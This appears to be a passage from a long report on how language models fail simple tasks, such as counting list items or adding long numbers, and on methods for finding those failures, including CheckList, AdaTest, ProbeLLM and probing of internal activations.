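| Claude 3 Opus | 96.5% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.2% | 96.8% |

For Llama 2, solving the harder version of a problem was good evidence that the model could do the easy part. For the two strongest models it was almost no additional evidence, because they already got nearly all the easy problems right and their remaining errors had little to do with whether they could solve the harder version. In theory a person would score 100%, apart from careless slips. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes failed because it misread the question or was distracted by irrelevant details, so a failure doesn't always mean it lacked the skill. Its failures are also rare enough, at 3.2%, that someone could miss them in a handful of tries.

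*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests that human intuition misleads here because models can lack general abilities that people rely on to do the same tasks. In its example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was working on chess endgames. After several failures, it didn't check whether its positions were legal, although it had already loaded chess software that could do this. A person who noticed the problem would probably have checked.

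### What has changed since 2024

The experiments on expectations measured people, so their results don't go out of date when a model is replaced, though expectations may change as people get used to AI. The failure rates were measured on models that are now obsolete. The results on human checkers depend on both the people and the models, since the checkers were judging old models' answers. Better models may make errors that are rarer but no easier to spot.

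Zhou and colleagues' study also left out models that reason at length or use tools. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar problems in newer models, including OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. These anecdotes show that the problems persisted, but not how common they were.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people with reasoning models on 160 problems that involved inferring an explanation. People were right 48.7% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models failed, and 84.6% of the time on problems that at least three quarters got right. The correlation between human and model accuracy was 0.67, so human difficulty still predicts errors in reasoning models, but it accounts for less than half of the variation in model accuracy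 between problems.

Models can fail word puzzles that most people solve. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), more than 80% of people found the words "loll" and "illicit", which models missed 98% of the time. Both words have a doubled consonant, and models also have trouble with repeated letters in counting tests. Puzzle difficulty was more similar across models than between any model and people, so testing a second model may not reveal the first one's failures.

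Models also solve some problems that people get wrong. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, found that models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgements were wrong. The researchers checked those puzzles by hand and could not find a single cause.

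## CheckList: an experiment comparing planned and unplanned testing

Working through a list of skills can get people to test even the ones they take for granted. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a method called CheckList, then ran an experiment to see whether it helped people find more failures. The language systems they tested predate today's chat models, and each did one narrow job, such as sentiment analysis (judging whether a comment is positive, negative or neutral).

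CheckList's approach comes from software engineering, where testers often check what a program does with particular inputs without looking at its code. The approach therefore also works on commercial models whose inner workings are secret.

### How the method works

The tester first lists the skills the task requires. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest starting with ten, including vocabulary, negation, the order of events, and coping with typos. The tester then tries to write three kinds of test for each skill, which gives a grid with skills as rows and kinds of test as columns. The table shows how the negation row might look for a sentiment model. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote only minimum functionality tests for negation, so the other two examples are invented.

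| Kind of test | What the tester does | Example | The model fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Asks simple questions with known answers | "I didn't love the food" | It doesn't answer "negative" |
| Invariance | Makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer | "I didn't love the food" becomes "I did not love the food" | Its answer changes |
| Directional expectation | Makes a change that should affect the answer in a known way | "The food was good" becomes "The food was not good" | Its rating becomes more positive |

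Invariance and directional tests don't need an answer key. A tester could ask a chat model to count the words in a long list, then shuffle the list and ask again. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong. Adding a word should raise the count by one. But a model that always counts one word too few would pass both tests, so the tester still needs some questions with known answers.

Templates save the tester from writing every example by hand. The template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces 200 sentences from four negations, five verbs and ten nouns. This variety helps to catch a model that handles "didn't" correctly but not "can't say I". Google's sentiment service failed on 76.4% of the sentences from this template. Researchers have since used templates to generate school arithmetic problems.

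### Failures behind good benchmark scores

Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, along with two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. The research models had scored 92.7% and 94.8% on a standard benchmark of film reviews. The table gives failure rates on five of the tests, with an example or description of each.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
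|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That cabin crew is extraordinary" | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Replacing one place name with another | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| "The food is not poor" | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |

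Negation appeared in 18% of the film review examples, and BERT got 91.5% of those right. Yet it failed on most template sentences with the negation at the end. A real review probably contains other clues to the writer's opinion, so a model can often get it right without understanding the negation, but the template removes those clues.

The other tasks gave similar results. BERT and RoBERTa had beaten human accuracy on a benchmark for spotting duplicate questions. But BERT failed 98% of the tests that required it to tell "before" from "after", and treated questions about eating before 10pm and after 10pm as the same. Another version of BERT, which answered questions about short passages, got every question of one type wrong. For example, when the passage said that Aaron is an editor and Mark is an actor, and the question was who is not an actor, it answered Mark.

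Ribeiro and colleagues chose to report tests with high failure rates, so the figures don't measure how often customers would have met these errors. Also, when a model fails on all of the hundreds of sentences made from one template, the testers have found something closer to one flaw than to hundreds.

The researchers also tried CheckList with a team that already tested its product heavily. The team, which was behind Microsoft's sentiment service, used public benchmarks and its own tests of features such as negation and emojis, and had been fixing bugs that customers reported. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests and had time for about 20. The tests included hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and implied negation, as in "I wish it was good". The team found many bugs it hadn't known about.

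This is encouraging, but no second team spent five hours testing without CheckList. Ribeiro and colleagues also helped write the test code and didn't report the number of bugs, and Ribeiro worked at Microsoft too.

### The experiment

The user study had a comparison group. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 18 people with at least intermediate experience in natural language processing and gave each of them two hours, including instructions, to test how well BERT identifies duplicate questions. They told everyone to explore different skills and gave them access to the benchmark's questions. Six people got no further help, six got short descriptions of the skills in CheckList, and six got those descriptions and the template tools. Because time was short, everyone wrote only minimum functionality tests.

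| Average per participant | No further help | List of skills | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Skills tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

A bug here is a test whose failures the participant rated at least 3 out of 5 for severity, meaning worth investigating and fixing. Two tests that expose the same weakness count as two bugs, and participants who have just read that negation is an important skill may rate a negation failure as more severe than they otherwise would. Someone who hadn't written any of the tests rated the failures again and reached nearly the same totals, which makes biased ratings less of a concern but doesn't address the double counting.

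Most of the gain seems to have come from the list, which accounts for 3.3 of the 4 extra bugs. People without it mainly tested typos, vocabulary and synonyms, while those who had it together covered all the skills. About 54% of the tests in the list-only group revealed a bug, compared with 38% in the group without help, so the list-only group didn't find more bugs just by writing more tests.

The templates added only 0.7 bugs, which could easily be chance with six people per group. But counting bugs understates their value, because five wrong answers and 198 wrong answers both count as one bug, even though the larger test gives a much better estimate of the failure rate. Ribeiro and colleagues also noticed that people without templates sometimes tested the right skill but missed the failure because their examples were too similar. No group had templates without the list, so we can't tell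 how much templates would help on their own.

The gap of 3.3 bugs between testers with the list and those without it is harder to attribute to chance. If the margins reported for the two groups, 1.2 and 1.7 bugs, are standard deviations, chance is an unlikely explanation, though the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

The design may have favoured CheckList, because Ribeiro and colleagues had already tested BERT on this task and their list included skills they knew it lacked. However, the unaided group was more careful than most people who try out a chatbot. They were specialists who had two hours and were told to vary the skills they tested, so truly ad hoc testing would probably have found less.

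### The tester still matters

Testers who use the same checklist can still write different tests. In *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*, Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021) had five people write CheckList templates for a model that detects offensive content. All five worked from the same written guidelines and produced 18 to 25 templates each. The model failed on 20% of the examples from one person's templates and 38% of those from another's. A failure rate therefore depends on the tests as well as the model.

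The work was also slow, taking each person half a day to two days, and the template writers said starting from scratch was difficult. It is also hard to know when to stop, because when a round of testing finds nothing, the model may be sound or the tester may have run out of ideas. *Beyond Testers' Biases* (2023) describes how testers tend to stay close to their initial ideas, and offers them a map of related concepts, generated by a language model, to widen the search.

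### Letting a language model propose the tests

In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) used a language model to write the tests. Their tool, AdaTest, prompts GPT-3 with a few existing tests to generate similar ones. It runs these on the target model and lists the most likely failures first. The user keeps the valid tests, which go into the next prompt, so the suggestions move towards inputs the target model gets wrong. One user started with "This is not good", which a sentiment model correctly rated as negative. A few rounds later, the user reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the model rated as positive with 94% confidence.

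Ten experts used both AdaTest and CheckList, with eight minutes for each task, and found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. CheckList had missed some of these failures. Ribeiro and colleagues' templates had found error rates of 4% or less for Microsoft's service on plainly positive comments and negated positive ones. With AdaTest, people discovered that the service got "I really liked this place" right but called "I really like this place" neutral, an error that a template written in the past tense would never reveal.

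In a second study, 24 people with no technical background found about ten times as many failures with AdaTest as they did by typing in their own examples. They always used AdaTest second, so practice may explain part of the gain. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for at most a 2.5-fold increase.

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, automated the trial and error by which people find failures, citing "strawberry" as an example. One model invents a task for another, writes code to set and score it, and discards the task if it is too similar to earlier ones. When GPT-4o tested itself this way, 5,000 attempts produced 1,330 new tasks. People judged 92.2% of the tasks valid and found the automatic scoring slightly too generous.

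Some of the failures were simple. When GPT-4o was asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it did the first two but did not replace "dog".

Other researchers look for patterns in the failures. *EvalTree* (2025) arranges capabilities in a tree, from broad to narrow, and uses the tree to profile a model's weaknesses. A more recent method writes new questions and groups the failures.

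### ProbeLLM, step by step

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, treat the hunt for failures as a search with a limited budget:

1. The software asks the target model questions from an existing benchmark until it has collected some failures.
2. It chooses between a broad search for new kinds of failure and a narrow search around an earlier question.
3. Another model, usually GPT-5.2, writes a new question. For a broad search it has to avoid topics already covered, and for a narrow one it changes details such as names. It can run code or search the web to work out the correct answer.
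4. The target model answers, and GPT-5.2 compares the answer with the reference. The software records the result and returns to step 2, up to a total of 100 questions per benchmark.
5. The software groups failures in which both the question and the error are similar. A language model then describes each group. It sees typical failures, and also borderline ones paired with similar questions that the target got right, which helps it to describe where the weakness ends.

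The choice in step 2 depends on a score for each kind of search:

score = (failures ÷ tries) + β × √(ln(total tries) ÷ tries)

The first part favours searches that have found many failures, and the second favours those tried only a few times. The constant β sets the balance. Suppose β is 0.5, the broad search has found 6 failures in 10 tries, and the narrow search has found 1 in 2. The broad search scores 0.85 and the narrow search scores 1.06, so the software tries the narrow search next, despite its lower failure rate. The software uses the same rule to choose which earlier question to build on.

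Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, starting from five benchmarks. The models got between 31% and 90% of the new questions wrong, depending on the model and the benchmark. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the failures on existing benchmarks fell into two groups, while those found with ProbeLLM fell into 11. The new questions cost less than 10 cents each on average.

These failure rates are high partly because the software searches for failures. Some apparent failures may also be mistakes in the answer key, since human checkers judged only 93.6% of its answers correct. In one test, GPT-5.2 got 29% of the questions wrong. If about 6% of the answers in that test's key were wrong, they could account for up to a fifth of the apparent failures.

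Many of the failures aren't simple, either. One group of GPT-5.2's failures concerned hyperfine splitting, a specialised topic in spectroscopy. Finding simple failures this way would require an extra check, such as the one Kelly and colleagues used, that ordinary people can answer the questions.

A group's description is also only a hypothesis about why the model fails. *ProbeAgent* (2026) applies a stricter test to AI agents, which are language models with software that lets them carry out tasks. It creates new tasks that keep the suspected cause of a failure but change the setting, then checks whether the agent makes the same mistake.

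### Weaknesses that the tester shares

A model that writes tests may miss a weakness it shares with the model being tested. It may never generate a question that exposes the weakness, or it may put the same wrong answer in the answer key. Computing answers with code prevents many of these errors in the key, at least for calculations, but it doesn't supply the missing questions.

Huang and colleagues' results hint at this problem. ProbeLLM found 10 groups of failures in GPT-5.2 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama 3.3 70B wrote the questions, but only 5 in a separate test where GPT-5.2 apparently wrote them itself. For a small Mistral model, GPT-5.2's questions seem to have revealed slightly more groups (16) than those of the other two writers (13 and 14). GPT-5.2 may therefore be worse at finding its own weaknesses than those of other models, but these few counts aren't enough to be sure.

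Using a test writer from another company changes the questions, but different models can still share errors. When Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the test writer, it proposed more unusual and interdisciplinary tasks. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both report that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) compared pairs of models that judged the same claims. With one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activations, both models accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different ones. With another method, the small advantage of mixing families disappeared.

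The overlap probably depends on the skill. There was almost no overlap in Uzan and Pinter's letter-counting test, so a second model could be a useful check for that skill.

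## Counting the items in a list: a battery of 1,300 prompts

Counting is a narrow enough skill that a short program can write both the questions and the answer key, so testers don't have to rely on a language model that may share the weakness they are looking for. In September 2026 Ait Hou and colleagues used this approach to test how well models count the items in a list. Every prompt used the same wording, "How many items are inside the brackets? Return only one integer.", followed by a list such as [beach door window letter bird].

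The lists had 3 to 15 items and were of five kinds: common English nouns, rare English words, everyday nouns in one other language (Spanish, Russian, Chinese or Arabic), a mixture of those four languages, and random strings of consonants and digits such as "7nyh5". There were 20 lists for each combination of length and kind, which makes 13 × 5 × 20 = 1,300 prompts. Every model received the same prompts.

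The seven models were Qwen 2.5 in three sizes (14, 32 and 72 billion parameters), Gemma 2-27B, OLMo 2-32B, Llama 3.1-70B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to reason before it answers. All are open-weight, so anyone can download them and examine their internal calculations. They date from 2024 and early 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are well ahead of them. Ait Hou and colleagues used greedy decoding, and only R1-Distill wrote out any reasoning before its answer.

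### Right at ten items, wrong at eleven

The table shows how often Qwen 2.5-32B counted common nouns correctly, with 20 lists at each length.

| Items | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (%) | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 80 | 85 | 65 | 100 | 5 | 75 | 25 | 85 | 0 |

The model correctly counted all 20 lists of ten items but only one of the 20 lists of eleven. Most of its wrong answers were 12. Luck can't explain a difference that large. A model with a true accuracy below about 86% would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 20 right, and one with a true accuracy above about 22% would have less than a 5% chance of getting one or none right.

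Ten is a natural length for a casual test because it is round and easy to check. A tester who tried ten nouns would have seen a correct answer and concluded that the model could count. More lists of ten would have strengthened that belief, and so would lists of three, four or six. Someone who tried eleven nouns would have made the opposite mistake and concluded that the model couldn't count past ten, although it got 85% of the lists of 14 right. The average for common nouns was 70%, which matches neither result.

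To measure this pattern, the researchers compared accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items with accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15, across all five kinds of list. The other columns in the next table cover all lengths, and the column on low answers covers only common nouns.

| Model | Even minus odd (points) | Wrong answers that were too low | Common nouns right | Random strings right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
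| Qwen 2.5-32B | +40 | 46% | 70% | 92% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +39 | 92% | 45% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | +36 | 75% | 58% | 77% |
| Gemma 2-27B | +24 | 94% | 38% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | +10 | 11% | 86% | 93% |
| OLMo 2-32B | +5 | 95% | 30% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | −24 | 99% | 43% | 54% |

Four of the models were much better at counting lists of even length than lists of odd length. Llama mostly under-counted, and got none of its 100 lists of 11 to 15 common nouns right. OLMo gave a few numbers especially often, above all 11, which made up a quarter of its wrong answers.

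A model that often gives the same number can seem good at counting lists of that length. OLMo counted 85% of the lists of 11 random strings correctly, compared with 25% of the lists of 10 and 35% of the lists of 12. It probably did well at 11 partly because it gives 11 as its answer so often. Oddly, it also counted every list of five common nouns correctly but only 55% of the lists of four.

The patterns don't simply follow from a model's size or maker. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model didn't share the larger Gemma's weakness at odd lengths. Ait Hou and colleagues found that Qwen already had the odd-even gap before the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant, and that this training widened the gap from 47 to 77 points on common nouns. They haven't found anything in the training data that explains why a model favors particular numbers.

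The wrong answers are distinctive enough to identify a model. Given 40 wrong answers from one of the seven models, a classifier named the right one 93% of the time, while guessing would be right 14% of the time. Dai and Fan, the Stanford researchers who measured how far models can count repeated symbols, used the same idea to test a reseller that offered access to models under many names. The models sold under all eight Claude names they tried made nearly identical errors. The operator confirmed that it served one Claude model under all eight names, and a small OpenAI model under the names of several GPT and Grok models.

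The odd-even gap persisted through three rewordings of the question and a version that asked how many arguments the model would pass to a piece of software. But when Ait Hou and colleagues told Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 2-27B to list the items before giving the number, both were right at least 98% of the time for both even and odd lengths. OLMo improved almost as much. Writing the items down helps here just as spelling out "strawberry" does. Training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will write them down, since R1-Distill reasoned before answering and still had a gap of 39 points.

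### What the random strings rule out

Every model counted the random strings better than the common nouns, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though the strings took up more tokens. In one example, eleven common nouns took up 11 tokens in Qwen's tokenizer and eleven random strings took up 49. If models miscounted because items are split into several tokens, the random strings should have been the hardest lists.

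This rules out the simple claim that more tokens per item make a list harder to count, at least for these models and lists. Models can also fail when no item is split into multiple tokens, as Qwen 2.5-32B did on common nouns that were a single token each.

This result doesn't rule out every explanation based on the input. Random strings are also easier to tell apart than ordinary nouns, which may help a model keep track of them, and that benefit could hide any harm from the extra tokens. A cleaner test would change the number of tokens while keeping the items equally distinctive. The kind of item clearly matters in some way. Qwen 2.5-32B did worst on mixed languages, where it got no lists of 9, 11 or 15 items right, even though these lists used fewer tokens than the random strings. We also can't infer much from this result about counting letters, which are hidden inside tokens.

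Another possibility is that models count the chunks of text between spaces. The researchers tested this on Qwen 2.5-32B by making one item in each list a two-word phrase such as "new york". For lists with an even number of items, 65% to 78% of the answers matched the number of items, and at most 12.5% matched the number of chunks. For lists of eleven items, 85% of the answers were 12, which is the number of chunks, but the model also tends to answer 12 when all eleven items are single words.

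### Looking for the count inside the model

A wrong answer could mean that the model never worked out the count, or that it had the count and lost it on the way to the answer. Ait Hou and colleagues used linear probes to investigate, as Datta and colleagues did for letters. They gave each model 520 lists of common nouns and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the point where it was about to answer. The probe is a formula of this kind:

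estimated count = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_dh_d

Here h₁ to h_d are the activations. The researchers fitted the constant b and the weights w to four fifths of the lists, penalising large weights to discourage memorising. They then applied the formula to the remaining lists and rounded each result to a whole number.

When a model's answer was wrong, the probe still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. For Qwen 2.5-32B on lists of 11 items, the probe was right 85% of the time and the model 5%. On lists of 15 items, the figures were 93% and 0%.

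Several controls make it unlikely that the probes were just good at guessing:

- Probes fitted to shuffled counts were right only about 7% of the time, roughly what chance would give with 13 possible lengths.
- Always guessing the most common true length among a model's errors would have been right 11% to 26% of the time.
- Probes fitted to the number that the model actually gave recovered it in only 40% to 76% of the errors. The true count was therefore easier to read from the activations than the wrong answer that was about to appear. This contrast was weaker for OLMo and Llama.

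Counting how often the probe was right and the model wrong would prove little. For OLMo, this happened on 66.5% of lists, but the probe was right on 96.2% of all lists and the model wrong on 69.8%, so the two would coincide 67% of the time even if they were unrelated.

Other measurements suggest that the error arises late in the computation. The researchers converted the activations at intermediate layers into answers, as if each layer were the last. In samples of failures from Qwen 2.5-14B, Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 2-27B, the correct digit ranked above the wrong one in the middle layers but fell below it near the end.

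But, as with letters, the model may not use the count that a probe can read. Dai and Fan tested this in six other open-weight models. Changing the count that a probe could read at the end of the prompt almost never changed the model's answer. In three of the models, they could shift the answer by altering the count signal at the positions of all the items, about halfway through the layers. The count at the end of the prompt may therefore be a by-product of the calculation.

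The probe for common nouns could also have picked up the length of the prompt, because each extra noun usually adds a token. Dai and Fan separated count from length by scattering a target item among other items. They could read the number of targets and the total length almost independently of each other, so length alone doesn't explain why their probes worked. But they used different models and lists, so the same may not be true of the common-noun probe.

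Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, found errors arising in late layers of smaller models too. Asked how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 answered 8, the 3-billion one answered 14, and the smallest Qwen 2.5 answered 8. Venkatesh could recover the count with probes in all three models, and traced each wrong answer to a late MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of a layer that transforms the activations at each position separately. Switching off that MLP changed the answer.

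Small changes to the prompt also had large effects here. Putting commas between the apples corrected the answers of the larger Llama and the small Qwen. Two bigger Qwen models counted ten apples correctly, but when a banana replaced the fifth apple, leaving nine apples, one answered 10 and the other 8. These results come from a few prompts, so they show where an error can arise but not how often it does.

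### A repair that worked in one model and not another

If the same late error caused the odd-even gap in Qwen and Gemma, the same repair might work in both. Ait Hou and colleagues multiplied the output of one late MLP by −0.5, which halves it and reverses its effect. They chose the best layer using half of the odd-length failures and measured the result on the other half, across 20 random splits. The change fixed 20% of the failures in Qwen 2.5-32B and 25% in Qwen 2.5-14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2-27B.

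An earlier trial on eight failures had suggested that the repair would fix about 69% of Gemma's failures. The researchers attribute that figure to selection bias. With so few cases and many layers to choose from, one layer is likely to look good by luck. A handful of improvised questions is misleading for the same reason.

Even in Qwen, the change broke more answers than it fixed on the wider set of lists (182 against 84). Another method, which pushes the activations towards their average for the correct count, fixed up to 28% of Gemma's failures. But applying a similar push to lists that Gemma had counted correctly reduced its accuracy on them from 100% to 35%.

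The visible error was the same in both models, but the component that could partly reverse it in Qwen had little effect in Gemma. The researchers don't know why. They also tried to predict whether the repair would work in Mistral Small, a model from another company, based on how concentrated its wrong answers were. They predicted almost no effect, but the repair fixed 28% of the failures.

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, proposes a different cause for the late error. At its last step, a model scores each possible token by comparing its activations with a stored direction for that token. Garcia found that the direction that carries the count is nearly at right angles to the directions for the digits, so a change in the count barely changes their scores. Garcia tested this on several tasks, including list length, mainly in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

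The right angles alone are weak evidence. That model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in such a large space are almost always nearly perpendicular. Garcia acknowledges that the alignment is no different from random. The repairs are better evidence. Retraining only the directions for the nine digits raised accuracy on one counting task from 14% to 61% when the model had to choose among those digits, but accuracy was 0% when it could write freely. Adjusting the attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens, gave 83% accuracy on a mixture of tasks with free writing. So the trouble in this model probably starts before the last step.

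### Theories about the limits of counting

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network built around attention. Some researchers argue that this design limits how well a model can count, no matter how well it is trained.

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) analyses the task of counting how often one token appears in a sequence. Suppose a model represents every word as a direction in space and adds the directions up. If each animal has its own axis, "cat dog cat bird cat dog" adds up to (3, 2, 1), and the first coordinate is the number of cats. This method gives exact counts as long as the model has at least as many dimensions, d, as there are tokens in the vocabulary, m.

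When d is smaller than m, the directions can't all be perpendicular. Each dog then adds a little to the total for some other word. If m is at least twice d, some sequences of length n produce an error that grows at least in proportion to √n. In real models, m is far more than twice d. Garcia's Qwen3 model, for example, has about 152,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions.

Attention offers another way to count. The model can restrict its attention to the copies of the word being counted, and if there are c copies, each receives 1/c of the attention. To recover c, the model has to invert that fraction, which gets harder as c grows because neighboring fractions get closer together. 1/3 and 1/4 differ by 0.083, but 1/100 and 1/101 differ by only 0.0001. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the part of the network that inverts the fraction has to grow in proportion to the length of the sequence.

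In small transformers trained for the same study, errors increased with the size of the vocabulary until the models did no better than guessing an average. More dimensions or layers delayed this but didn't prevent it. Four ready-made models with 2 to 4 billion parameters also made larger errors on longer sequences. The proofs for deep networks assume limits on how sharply the network can respond to small differences, so they show that exact counting becomes difficult to learn, not that it is impossible.

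In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) studied whether a transformer can learn the rule that one more item means the next number. They trained small models on sequences of up to 50 items and tested them on sequences of 51 to 100. So that the models would see the larger numbers in training, they started some counts partway up, where five items might be numbered 61 to 65.

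The results depended on how a model represented the items' positions. With four layers and rotary embeddings, a common method, the best of five training runs reached 99% accuracy on the longer sequences. The other methods reached 46% to 84%. The rotary version failed when the test sequences were four times as long as the training ones. It also couldn't learn to count in repeating cycles of ten, which two of the other methods did perfectly. LSTMs, an older type of network that updates a running state after each item, succeeded on all the tasks with a single layer.

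Neither theory predicts that a model will fail at 11 items and succeed at 12. The battery only requires the number of items, so a model doesn't have to keep separate totals for different words, which is the source of the difficulty in Yehudai and colleagues' analysis. Training data surely includes many lists of 11 things, so Chang and Bisk's finding about unfamiliar lengths doesn't apply either. These theories may explain why transformers have trouble with very long sequences, but errors on short lists can have other causes.

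### Do models count on a finite set of states?

In the first version of *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan argued that models count with a limited number of internal states, much as a person counts on fingers. They asked 126 model versions to count repeated symbols. At each stage, a model received 16 sequences whose lengths varied by up to 20% around a central value L. If its average error was less than 5% of L, it moved on to longer sequences.

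Models gave answers close to the list's true length up to a point, then suddenly switched to round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when these were far off. Dai and Fan interpreted the switch as the point where a model ran out of states. Inside one model, Gemma 3 27B, they found that an orderly count signal disappeared just where the answers went wrong.

The scoring in this version was lenient, since a model could be off by four on average and still pass at a length of 100. The current version accepts only exact answers and defines a model's capacity as the length beyond which it is usually wrong.

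It also shows that, past that length, the signal in an early layer kept rising with the true count in five of six open-weight models, though only 30% to 50% as steeply as before. In the last layer of all six, the signal fell as the true count rose. The researchers could no longer read the exact count anywhere. This looks more like a blurred count that the later layers fail to turn into an answer than like running out of fingers.

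Gemini 3.7 Flash's results fit the finger analogy especially poorly. Its capacity was about 350, but in 32 of its 47 errors past that limit, its answer was exactly 100 too low. When asked only for the last digit of the count, it was right for 233 of 240 lengths up to 479. A model that had run out of states shouldn't still get the last digit right. However, Gemini reasons before it answers, so the errors of 100 may come from a mistake in its written reasoning.

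Dai and Fan still hypothesize that counting draws on a limited capacity that also matters for long tasks. If they are right, giving a model other work should reduce how far it can count. In repeated tests, only one of the extra tasks had a clear effect on Claude Sonnet 5. Gemini 3.7 Flash showed a weaker effect, which was not clearly different from the effect of making the prompt longer.

Dai and Fan's study conflicts with that of Ait Hou and colleagues mainly on whether the correct count is still present inside the model when its answer is wrong. Ait Hou and colleagues usually found an almost exact count, while Dai and Fan found only a rough signal. But the battery stops at 15 items, and Dai and Fan tested lengths beyond each model's limit, so both could be right about the lengths they tested. A single limit doesn't explain the odd-even pattern, though, because a model that has passed its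 limit at 11 items shouldn't recover at 12.

The studies also test slightly different skills. Dai and Fan's sequences repeat one symbol, separated by commas, while Ait Hou and colleagues' lists contain different items separated by spaces. Llama 3.1-70B counted identical letters reliably up to 16 but got every list of 11 to 15 common nouns wrong. Some of that difference may be because Ait Hou and colleagues used a compressed version of Llama.

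For repeated symbols, newer models do only slightly better on the whole. The median capacity was 27 for models released in 2024, 44 for those from 2025 and 56 for those from 2026. Some new models do much worse than the ones they replaced. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4.6 counted to 618, Opus 4.7 to 158 and Opus 5 to 179. These measurements run to about August 2026, so they don't include the strongest models of the autumn. Running Ait Hou and colleagues' battery on the leading models would be an easy way to find out how well they count lists of different words, such as eleven common nouns.

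## Adding long numbers: how errors grow and what kinds they are

Sums are as easy to generate and mark as lists, and testers can make them harder just by using longer numbers. Adding two 60-digit numbers is tedious for a person, but it takes only the skills a child uses to add two-digit ones. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested models on numbers of 1 to 100 digits. They drew 100 random pairs for each length, 10,000 sums in all, and sent every model the same request: "What is A + B? Write just the answer."

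The researchers, who work at Google, tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and all have successors. The researchers also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with permission to run code. They don't report how much hidden reasoning the models did before answering, which could matter a lot for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They marked leniently, counting a reply as correct if any number in it was the right answer.

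Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Bigger models generally did better. Accuracy fell unevenly, and some models added certain longer numbers more reliably than shorter ones. With code, Gemini usually wrote a short program to do the sum. It still made occasional errors because it didn't run a program or miscopied the result.

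### One sum and four wrong answers

Most of the errors were of two kinds, which one sum can illustrate. To add 472,638 and 325,414 by the school method, we work from the right and carry a 1 whenever a column adds up to 10 or more.

| | 100,000s | 10,000s | 1,000s | 100s | 10s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 4 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Second number | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Carried in | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
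| Column total | 7 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Digit written | 7 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The answer is 798,052. The hundreds add up to 10, just enough to carry, and the ten-thousands add up to 9, just too few. Bie and colleagues call a mistake at a borderline column like these a close carry error. A model that fails to carry from the hundreds writes 797,052, and one that wrongly carries from the ten-thousands writes 898,052.

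The other kind of error is misalignment, in which the digits of one number shift sideways relative to the other number. If the second number shifts one place to the right, the model in effect adds 4,726,380 and 325,414 and writes 5,051,794. If the second number shifts three places, the model writes 472,963,414.

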